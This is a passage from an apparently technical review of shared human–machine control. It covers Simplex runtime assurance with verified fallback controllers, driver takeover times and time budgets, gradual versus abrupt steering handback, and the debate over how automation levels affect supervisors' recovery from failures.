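A collision guard is simpler, but it must check the blended path and reject it if it leads into the bollard. Checking only the human input would not help here, because both inputs are safe on their own. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, notes that guards can also discard useful knowledge. In the paper's example, people are waiting in front of a lift. The operator hears that the lift is about to arrive and sends the robot straight ahead. The guard detects a blocked path and rejects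 her command, so the robot turns aside and gets caught at the edge of the moving crowd.

The remaining remedy is to give one party full control until both have passed the obstacle. This is the only choice when the two parties' commands cannot be combined into another definite command. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a person who commands "up" while the machine commands "right".

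However, the case for an outright switch depends on who or what receives control. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from her phone, wrongly thinks that the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. An outright switch gives her full control at that moment, whereas blending her input with a collision guard keeps the car on the road. Gradual handback is one response. The case for an outright switch is much stronger when control passes to a simple controller that engineers have already verified.

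### Simplex: switching to a verified controller

Runtime assurance means monitoring a controller that nobody has fully verified and overriding it before it causes harm. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine. A safety controller performs less well, but *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes it as simple enough to test exhaustively. A decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the motors.

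The safety controller may be a single fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller rolls the aircraft and then pulls it up.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out the concepts behind the safety proof. A state is admissible if it violates no safety limit. It is recoverable if the safety controller can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 1 metre from a wall, is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

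The proof proceeds one control cycle at a time. The machine starts in a recoverable state. In each cycle, the decision module allows the complex controller's command only if the next state will also be recoverable. Otherwise the safety controller takes over, and by definition it keeps the machine recoverable. The machine therefore never reaches an inadmissible state. The proof holds for any complex controller, including a badly trained neural network or a controller that an attacker has taken over.

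A common way to check the next state is to shrink the recoverable region by the distance the machine can move in one cycle. Jäger and colleagues did this for their 2025 parcel robot, which had to stay within 1 metre of its path. In simulations that started in the region they considered recoverable, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path under the fallback controller. It could move 0.05 metres per cycle, so they set the limit on deviation at 0.631 metres. The table gives their simulation results for a track with sharp corners.

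| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Partly trained controller alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Partly trained controller with Simplex | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fully trained controller alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained controller with Simplex | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the 1-metre limit, but on this track they were hardly any faster under Simplex than the fallback alone. The fully trained controller had a larger advantage on a gently curving track, where it averaged 0.54 m/s with Simplex, compared with 0.50 m/s for the fallback.

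The partly trained controller also strayed further than the calculated 0.681 metres. The team attributes this to sharp turns that the analysis did not cover, despite its nearly 1.2 million simulated runs. Simulating many starting states does not prove anything about the states in between.

Their 2026 version replaces these samples with a mathematical analysis of whole ranges of states. Before the robot sets off, the team calculates the positions and headings from which each fallback can recover, separately for different curves in the path. During the drive, the decision module uses only the results for the curves ahead, rather than applying those for the worst curve everywhere. It can also choose among several fallback controllers, and it allows the learned controller's command if at least one of them could recover afterwards. Jäger and colleagues report that this design kept the robot safe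 when they introduced faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the control cycle.

### What the proof covers, and why the last switch is often binary

Any Simplex proof depends on its model of the machine and its surroundings. If the pavement is icier than the model allows, a state that the decision module treats as recoverable may not be. The proof also covers only the limits the designer wrote down, so a parcel robot that stays within 1 metre of its path can still hit a pedestrian standing on that path.

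The decision module and the safety controller also have to work in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee. Sensors are another shared weakness, because if a scanner fails to detect a pedestrian, both controllers treat the pavement as empty.

Engineers disagree about how much of the design needs verification. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, one school focuses verification mostly on the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic, so that a machine can be certified even if its main controller does not meet current standards. Another makes no assumptions about the safety controller. Without a verified safety controller, the cycle-by-cycle proof does not work, and the monitor needs some other way to establish that a command is safe.

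Even with a verified backup, deciding when to switch is difficult. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in a Simplex design. Its system calculates everywhere the vehicle could soon be and switches to the safety controller if that area overlaps with an obstacle or with anywhere another vehicle could reach. The switch happens too early if the calculation overestimates the area and too late if it misses part of it.

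Some forms of runtime assurance intervene by degrees. A safety filter changes a dangerous command by the smallest amount that makes it safe, which preserves more of the main controller's intended behavior. But Jäger and colleagues point out that the calculation may take too long on a small computer, and that small fluctuations near a safety limit can switch the correction on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. A system can also blend the commands of the learned and verified controllers, but these may cancel out and leave the machine stuck somewhere neither controller alone would have stopped it. The designer would also have to prove that every mixture is safe, because a proof for the verified controller alone doesn't cover the mixtures.

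Blending also lets part of a faulty command through. Suppose the grocery robot's planner fails to detect a wall and commands 6 km/h, while the safety controller commands a stop. If the planner keeps a 10 percent share, the robot hits the wall at 0.6 km/h. Switching fully to the safety controller removes the planner's influence and doesn't rely on the planner's own confidence, which may be highest when the planner is wrong.

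For these reasons, designers of critical systems often keep the last switch binary even where the modes above it are graded. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes how this lets engineers certify only the decision module and the simple controller in advance. They can then improve the advanced controller without repeating the safety proof, as long as the machine and its limits stay the same.

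The grocery robot could combine both approaches. The cost thresholds would determine whether it acts alone, asks or holds, and a separate monitor would override any of these modes and brake if the robot came too close to an obstacle. At 6 km/h with a braking deceleration of 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before braking starts, so the monitor must trigger braking while at least 1.6 metres are clear.

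That distance is enough only for stationary obstacles. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers about 2.7 metres before the robot stops, which raises the required distance to 4.2 metres. On a busy pavement, a monitor set to that distance would make the robot brake almost constantly. Slowing to 2 km/h there would work better, because it reduces the required distance to about 1.2 metres.

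## Handing control back to a person

A backup controller can take over in a fraction of a second, but a driver who has been reading needs several seconds to start responding and may steer unsteadily for some time afterward. A designer who relies on a person therefore has to decide how early the system should signal a handover and whether it should transfer control all at once or gradually.

Most of the research concerns cars, which often cannot wait for a person to respond. But the grocery robot can usually stand on the pavement until its operator replies, even if that takes 20 seconds.

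### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car drives itself on a motorway while its driver reads on a tablet. The car detects roadworks ahead and issues a takeover request, typically a sound and a flashing icon on the dashboard. The driver then has to do several things before she is properly in control.

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Notices the alert | Whether she responds at all |
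| Eyes | Looks up at the road | Time until her gaze reaches the road |
| Hands | Puts down the tablet and takes the wheel | Time until her hands are on the wheel |
| Understanding | Works out what is ahead and beside her, and whether to brake or steer | Mirror checks, choice of manoeuvre |
| First deliberate input | Steers or brakes | Usually 2 degrees of steering or 10 percent of brake pedal travel |
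| Stable control | Holds her lane smoothly | Variation in lane position, small steering corrections |

The steps overlap. *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes looking and deciding as a mental process that runs in parallel with the physical one. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel before she knows why she needs to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that some researchers have noticed that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly changes from one situation to another. Detecting hands on the wheel is thus weak evidence that the driver has understood the situation.

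Many drivers also go back and forth between steps. Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues observed 19 people in a driving simulator for *How Will Drivers Take Back Control in Automated Vehicles* (2021). When the car asked them to take over, they often alternated between driving and their other task. *Interrupted by my car*, by Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues, treats the transfer of control as a kind of interruption and divides it into ten stages. A car that gives up all control when the driver first touches the wheel may do so just as she is about to return to her other task.

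Takeover time runs from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first deliberate input. Takeover quality is how well she then drives, including how close she comes to the obstacle, how hard she brakes or swerves, and how steadily she holds her lane. In studies that van Dintel reviews, drivers needed 6 to 9 seconds to steady their lane position and up to 40 seconds for their small steering corrections to settle.

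A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, point out that fast takeovers typically happen in urgent situations, and that several experiments found fast responses combined with severe braking or steering. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover quality in use and no accepted standard. A driver who stays many seconds away from a collision scores well on one common indicator, even if she did so by braking abruptly.

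### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants and extracted 520 mean or median takeover times, converting the medians into estimated means. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants were given a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds.

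Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative, because the other conditions stay the same.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
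| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| A takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Holding a device delays a takeover more than the visual task does, probably because the driver has to put the device down and move her arms. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. They also expect preparing and training drivers to help more than new alerts. Alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, though they could still improve takeover quality.

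A longer time budget makes drivers slower to take over because they do not always respond as fast as they can. If they have time, they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. This may also explain why age has no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people in their sixties or seventies. Older drivers may react more slowly but choose to take over promptly.

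Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 takeover times. Its baseline is an urgent takeover with an audible alert, no other road users, and a driver who has been doing a hands-free visual task. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for this case. A handheld device raises the figure to 2.71 seconds, other road users to 2.58, and low urgency to 3.43. The effects multiply in this model, so a driver holding a phone in traffic would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

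### Why the average is a poor guide

A time budget of 2.72 seconds would be too short for many drivers. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed to the right, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times across conditions, so anything that slows the average driver is likely to delay the slowest ones by more.

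The published mean takeover times also exclude some of the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to average. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to set a general safe time budget.

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. For comparison, Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The mean response time was 1.14 seconds overall and ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. People may respond faster in real cars because the danger is real. But the manufacturers' drivers may also have been watching the road more closely than people reading in a simulator, so the difference doesn't justify shortening the time budget for distracted drivers.

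### A worked time budget

In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers were reading when they received a non-urgent request in light traffic. Their mean takeover time was 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. To estimate how long the slower drivers take, the designer has to assume a shape for the distribution. A lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice because it has a long right tail. Its two parameters are

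σ² = ln(1 + (1.79/3.61)²) = 0.220, so σ = 0.469

μ = ln 3.61 − σ²/2 = 1.174

and the time by which a given share of drivers has responded is

*t* = exp(μ + *z*σ)

where *z* comes from the normal distribution and is 1.645 for 95 percent and 2.326 for 99 percent. The table also gives the distance the car covers at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the times for older drivers in the same experiment, whose mean was 4.33 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

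| Share of drivers who have responded | Young drivers | Distance at 25 m/s | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 s | 81 m | 4.0 s |
| 95% | 7.0 s | 175 m | 7.8 s |
| 99% | 9.6 s | 241 m | 10.3 s |
| 99.9% | 13.8 s | 344 m | 14.0 s |

The assumed shape of the distribution matters most for the slowest drivers. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, 99 percent of the young drivers would respond within 7.8 seconds, nearly two seconds less than under the lognormal. Under the lognormal, about one young driver in 125 would still not have responded after the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows before the car begins to stop.

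These times end when the driver first steers or brakes, before the manoeuvre is complete. Liang and colleagues therefore define the time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. One experiment they cite tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate. Adding 4 seconds to the 99 percent figure gives a budget of 13.6 seconds, so the car would have to recognise the problem from 341 metres away.

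The calculation also leaves out drivers who are asleep or ill, and it doesn't measure how well anyone drives. A driver holding a phone in dense traffic may need longer than these readers. The figures for the slowest drivers are the least certain, because many takeover experiments have only about 20 participants, too few to observe the slowest 1 percent.

The car can reduce the distance it needs by slowing down while it waits. If it decelerates at 1 m/s², it covers 194 metres instead of 241 in 9.6 seconds, and the driver takes over at about 55 km/h. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it stops in 156 metres, which is less than the 175 metres it would travel without slowing in the time it took 95 percent of the young drivers to respond. Where stopping is safe, a car whose brakes and sensors still work therefore does not need to depend on the driver's response.

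### Too little time and too much

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then slowly get worse once it exceeds what drivers need. If the budget is too short, drivers overreact or collide. If a request comes long before any visible problem, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. An early handback also wastes time in which the car could have kept driving itself.

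The curve is a proposal that nobody has yet measured as a whole. The evidence is much better for short budgets than for long ones. Liang and colleagues tabulate 11 studies that recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. In eight, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Those studies show that 7 seconds, for example, works better than 4, but not where extra time stops helping. In one study in the table, experimenters tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable. In another experiment, however, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

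The right time budget also depends on speed. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, 7 seconds suited speeds between 100 and 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h. They conclude that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the budget accordingly. It could base the prediction on the traffic, the road, and sensors in the wheel and pedals, all of which they rate as widely validated. They describe cameras that track the driver's eyes as ready for use in the text, but only as "emerging" in their table.

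If the prediction is wrong, an adaptive budget can give the driver too little time, for example when the driver looks alert but is thinking about something else. The designer can limit this error by setting a minimum budget that the prediction can lengthen but not shorten. For events known well in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car can give an early notice and make the request later.

### Giving back the steering gradually

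In an abrupt handback, the automation releases the steering wheel completely as soon as the driver intervenes. In a gradual handback, it continues to apply a guiding torque to the wheel for a while as the driver steers. Engineers call this haptic shared control.

Van Dintel compared the two methods with 30 drivers in a moving simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h along a straight three-lane motorway while the driver played Angry Birds on a screen beside her. Every 1.5 to 2 minutes, a stationary car appeared in her lane, and she had either 5 or 7 seconds to take over and change lanes to avoid it. Each driver completed ten takeovers with each method, making 600 in all.

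With the abrupt method, all control passed to the driver once she applied more than 2 newton-metres of torque to the wheel or pressed the brake pedal past 10 percent. With the gradual method, the same actions reduced the automation to a guiding torque, which helped her stay in a lane or move into the next one.

| Measure | Gradual handback compared with abrupt |
|---|---|
| Takeover time | No significant difference |
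| Shortest time to collision | Longer, so safer |
| Peak sideways acceleration | Lower |
| Variation in the car's sideways position | Lower |
| Gap to the stationary car when passing it | Smaller, so less safe |
| Collisions | 1, against 4 with abrupt handback |
| Drivers' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction | No significant difference |

Drivers with gradual handback steered around the obstacle earlier and more smoothly, but passed closer to it. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020) report in the conference paper on the experiment, *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, that these drivers also turned the wheel more slowly.

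The collision counts are weak evidence. In all five cases the driver had not reacted in time, and the two methods are identical until the driver reacts. If both were equally safe, chance alone would split five collisions at least this unevenly about three times in eight. Van Dintel also replaced the data from these runs with the same driver's averages from other runs, so the other rows of the table describe only successful takeovers. Because of a logging error, 45 of the 150 abrupt handbacks intended to give the driver 7 seconds gave only 5, and he analysed them with the 5-second runs.

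In *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode*, Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018) added a mode between automated and manual driving in which the driver and the system share the steering. In simulator experiments, this significantly reduced unstable steering during the transfer. They note that drivers may steer unstably even when they are watching the road, so an attentive driver may still need help with the steering.

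How much gradual handback helps depends on what it is compared with. According to van Dintel, a later experiment by Wada's group found that drivers held a steadier position with gradual handback than when the automation switched off at the moment of the request. But the group found no significant difference between gradual handback and automation that kept steering until the driver intervened, then switched off. Much of the advantage may therefore come from keeping the car steered while the driver gets ready, which an abrupt handback can also do if it waits for the driver to intervene.

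### When drivers fight the wheel

The smaller gap in the Delft experiment probably came from the automation's planned lane change, which always took 4 seconds. With a 5-second budget, drivers took about 2 seconds to respond, which left 3 seconds to get past the stationary car, so they needed a sharper turn than the motor was guiding them through. The opposing forces on the wheel were significantly larger with the 5-second budget than with the 7-second one. Van Dintel recommends adapting the planned path to the urgency and to the driver's first movements.

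How much drivers resist the car's steering also depends on who started the handback. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) tested this with 16 drivers at the University of Leeds. In each of 12 trials, the car drove itself for about five minutes while the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. In some trials a recorded voice then asked her to take over, and in the others she took over unprompted after completing 280 searches. She put her hands on the wheel and pressed a button when she was ready, with no time limit. The car controlled its own speed throughout.

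Steering passed to the driver in one of four ways. The first phase lasted 2, 7 or 15 seconds, and then she received a message to change lanes.

| Method | First phase | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | No help | No help |
| Delayed | Strong lane keeping | No help |
| Delayed-assisted | Strong lane keeping | Resistance if a car is in the blind spot |
| Assisted | Lane departure assistance | Resistance if a car is in the blind spot |

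With strong lane keeping, drivers who had taken over unprompted applied about 46 percent more steering torque than those who had responded to a voice prompt. Without it, the two groups did not differ significantly. Strong lane keeping thus supports a driver who has just been interrupted but hinders one who has already decided to drive. Maggi and colleagues suggest that drivers may assume that whoever started the transfer is in charge of the steering.

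Drivers who took over unprompted also prepared for longer, requesting control an average of 9.5 seconds after they stopped the arrow task, compared with 5.0 seconds for drivers who responded to the voice. The unprompted drivers held the wheel longer before pressing the button and reported a slightly higher mental workload.

The delayed method can look gradual, but it held the car in its lane for up to 15 seconds and then removed all help at once. After a spoken request, half of the participants wandered more in their lane with this method. Maggi and colleagues think that these drivers had left the steering to the car and were unprepared when its help ended. The drivers also judged their own authority over the steering poorly. They rated it 5.1 out of 7 on average, with no significant difference between the four methods. A display that shows who is steering might reduce this confusion, but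 the experiment did not test one.

### How long the help should last

In the Leeds experiment, the crash rate during the lane change was 50 percent lower after a 15-second first phase than after a 2-second one, and 32.5 percent lower than after a 7-second one. This result favours giving drivers more time before they have to change lanes. It does not show that a gradual transfer is safer than an abrupt one, because the comparison also includes the immediate method, in which drivers steered without help from the start.

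Maggi's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (2022), gives more specific timings from this and later simulator work. When the car asked for the handback, strong steering assistance helped most in the first 5 seconds, before drivers had committed to steering. Drivers could cope with a lane change only after about 10 seconds, whether they or the car had started the handback. A driver who could keep the car in its lane with help was therefore not necessarily ready to judge the surrounding traffic.

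The Delft results suggest that 10 seconds is not a fixed limit. Drivers there avoided the stationary car in 595 of 600 takeovers, although they had at most 7 seconds. But they could see the obstacle, had working mirrors and repeated the same manoeuvre many times. The Leeds simulator had a single screen, and drivers had to infer from the resistance in the wheel that another car was in their blind spot. These conditions may partly explain the longer time at Leeds.

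Maggi also tried intermittent guidance, to provoke small conflicts that would make drivers engage with the steering sooner. This did not particularly help drivers who took over unprompted. It may have sped up the others, but the evidence is tentative, and a designer would need a good reason to make a car deliberately push its driver.

### What simulators cannot show

Simulators let researchers create dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but drivers may take more risks or respond less urgently when they know a mistake has no consequences. In the Delft simulator, a car that hit another vehicle drove through it.

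Repetition is a more serious problem. The Delft drivers took over 20 times in about an hour, after two practice takeovers, but the driver of a reliable automated car might go for months without an urgent request. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Averages over many takeovers therefore describe practised drivers and do not capture the inattention that develops over weeks of uneventful driving.

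Experiments of this size also cannot measure rare failures. Even if none of the 300 gradual handbacks at Delft had ended in a collision, the true collision rate could have been as high as 1 percent. A car maker would need far more evidence to show that one method prevents more deaths than the other.

The guidance in the Delft and Leeds experiments also came from automation that could locate the lane. In a real car, the automation may be handing back control because it can no longer detect the lane markings. If it kept applying a guiding torque, it might pull the driver towards the wrong place. Gradual handback then has the same flaw as any lower mode that depends on the failed part.

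### Matching the handback to its cause

Whether to hand control back gradually or abruptly should therefore depend on why the handback is happening and which functions still work. The table gives starting points for a car, and the designer would have to test them on real roads.

| Situation | Steering during the handback | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| The car approaches a planned exit and all its sensors work | Strong guidance for about 5 seconds, then a steady reduction | Early notice; no lane change for at least 10 seconds |
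| The driver takes over unprompted | Immediate release | Warnings about traffic in the blind spot |
| The car has lost the lane markings or doubts its position | Release as soon as the driver steers, with no guidance afterwards | Slow down from the moment of the request |
| An obstacle is a few seconds away | The car keeps control and brakes | Handback only after the danger has passed |

In the first case, the designer also has to check the rules, since UN Regulation 157 restricts steering help after the system switches off. In the third case, the automation should keep steering as well as it can until the driver acts, because releasing the wheel as soon as it requests a takeover would leave nobody in control for several seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car should bring itself to a stop.

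The guidance should also yield when the driver pushes firmly against it, because she may have seen something the car's sensors have missed. She may also be panicking, so the car still needs a collision guard with independent, working sensors.

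## Keeping the supervisor attentive and aware of the mode

A driver who hears a takeover request knows that she has to act. In supervised control, the machine can make a mistake without issuing a request, and she has to notice it herself. This may make supervised control the weakest mode on the ladder. While the machine works well, she has little to do and her attention drifts. When it fails, she has to work out what it was doing, often in the same bad weather or heavy traffic that caused the failure.

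The supervisor needs to know what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, found a moderate link between awareness and task performance. She also needs to know what the machine is doing. A mistaken belief about which operating mode is active, or about what that mode does, is called mode confusion.

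A supervisor who approves every move has more to do than one who only watches, but she may start approving without checking. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two earlier experiments in which software diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 percent in the other. Most of those who followed it had skipped at least one of the readings that would have exposed the mistake.

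In the grocery robot's cost calculation, this is *m*, the share of errors that the operator approves. If *m* is 0.21, one request to her can save at most 42 units. If *m* is 0.75, it can save at most 10 units, and asking her is the best choice only when the probability of an error is between about 0.02 and 0.07.

### More automation, harder recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more of a given job or also takes on later stages of the work. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

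| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The correlations compare rank orders and range from −1 to +1. They measure how consistently more automation goes with a better or worse result, but not how large the difference is. The results for workload and awareness were inconsistent across experiments, and some experiments found the opposite of the average effect.

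The loss was greatest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch's team suggested that people stay aware of the situation by choosing actions themselves. But the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, both from the same Berlin group, because the others did not measure recovery.

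In one of the two, Manzey and colleagues asked 56 engineering students to manage faults in the simulated life-support system. Some worked by hand. Others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended actions, or one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but students who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work. Students followed wrong diagnoses with all three aids, so limiting an aid to diagnosis does not by itself make people check it.

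### Which part of the task to leave with the person

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested the parts of a task separately. Thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which differed in how they divided monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out between the person and the computer. The automation failed several times during the trials.

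Automating the last function, carrying out the actions, helped most while everything worked, but people recovered from failures best at the levels where they still did this themselves. When the computer made the choice, people reported a lower workload and had better awareness, but performance improved only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

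These results only partly fit the 2014 boundary. Onnasch's team recommended keeping people involved in both choosing and acting, but this experiment gives a clear reason only for keeping them involved in acting. In the meta-analysis, the experiment's correlation between degree of automation and recovery was almost zero. It may therefore be more useful for a designer to ask which function the person would have to resume than how much to automate.

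*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives some support for leaving the last step with a person. A computer located and identified a target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this division of work than with full automation. Response speed is only an indirect sign of how well they would have recovered from a failure.

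The grocery robot's supervised mode is on the risky side of both boundaries, because the robot chooses each move and carries it out after one click. One remedy would be to let the robot move only while the operator holds down a button. This would involve her in the action without requiring her to steer over a delayed link. It would need a trial, since she could learn to hold the button while looking elsewhere.

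### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. They found little sign of the predicted effects in those four. Only one of them, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect. There was therefore little evidence either way about whether professionals are immune.

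Jamieson and Skraaning traced their doubts to control-room experiments that began in the late 1990s, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). They reported the fullest test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their awareness rose with automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. The predicted changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

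Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The failure was a valve that did not close. The support software itself kept working, and might be expected to help with such a fault.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which plant measurements were important, which operators may know from training. It did not ask what the measurements were at the time.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.
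- There were only eight crews.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because supervisors often have to handle faults in equipment that the automation controls. The objection about the number of crews is stronger, because with eight crews, a comparison of two levels has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeds about one standard deviation. The crews also met a faulty valve in every scenario, so only the first fault could have surprised them.

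In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real work is still an open question.

Later work has mostly shifted the argument to what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to show that defining failure as a sudden loss of automation is too narrow. A false sensor reading, for example, can make working software do the wrong thing. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that workload in a railway signalling simulation fell as automation increased, even during disruption. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation, though a middle level gave much of the benefit and might cost less.

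### What the dispute means for graded designs

Neither side shows that a middle level is safe merely because a person is involved. The 2014 meta-analysis found no level below which automation brought benefits at no cost. If its results carry over to real work, each step up improves ordinary performance and makes recovery harder. A designer can compare the two effects. If more automation gains *g* on each trouble-free trip and loses an extra *l* on each trip with a failure, it is worth having when the share of trips with a failure is below

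*g*/(*g* + *l*)

With *g* = 1 and *l* = 500, that is about one trip in 500. But *l* probably grows as failures become rarer, because a supervisor who has not seen a failure for months is less ready for one, so the calculation is probably optimistic.

The nuclear results matter most to designers whose supervisors, like the nuclear crews, are licensed, work in teams, follow written procedures and use displays made for the job. A car's owner has none of these advantages. Until there is better evidence, a designer of a car or a delivery robot should assume that its supervisors will recover badly, and test whether that is true. If testing confirms this and the machine can stop safely, it should go straight from autonomy to a stop.

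Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a single scale of levels can describe complex automation. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had defined fixed levels for the flight deck. Several airlines dropped the levels because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight guidance in ways that have no simple order. A designer of such a system should state who does what in each permitted combination, because the crew cannot learn this from a level number.

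### Who should trigger a change of level

Changing the level of autonomy during a task gives the supervisor something to do but also one more thing to track. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) summarises early experiments in which an operator could switch at any time between steering the robot with a joypad and clicking on a map to have it drive there itself.

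Chiou (2017), in *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, compared this arrangement with permanent remote driving and permanent autonomy in a simulated maze. In one part of the maze, he added noise to the robot's sensors. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot kept going. Operators who could switch did significantly better than those in either fixed mode on a combined measure of time and collisions. The set-up favoured switching, because each fixed mode was bound to do badly in one part of the maze. Operators' behaviour also varied widely, and one switched 37 times.

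Chiou then let the robot switch levels as well. His software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with a planner's estimate of the achievable speed, and changed the level if the gap stayed large. In simulation, this mixed initiative performed significantly better than leaving the decision to the person or the robot alone. Operators found robot-initiated switching easiest and human-initiated switching hardest. In a later search exercise with a real robot in a university building, human-initiated switching significantly outperformed remote driving.

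Low speed is a convenient trigger for software to take control from the operator, but a robot may be moving slowly for a good reason. If the operator is creeping forward to look for a casualty, a takeover would interrupt useful work, so she needs to be able to take back control at once.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found a clearer conflict between efficiency and awareness. Participants guided a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. They worked more efficiently and reported a lower workload when the robot decided whether they drove it or only monitored it, but reported being more aware of the situation when they made that decision themselves. Self-reported awareness can differ from what participants actually noticed.

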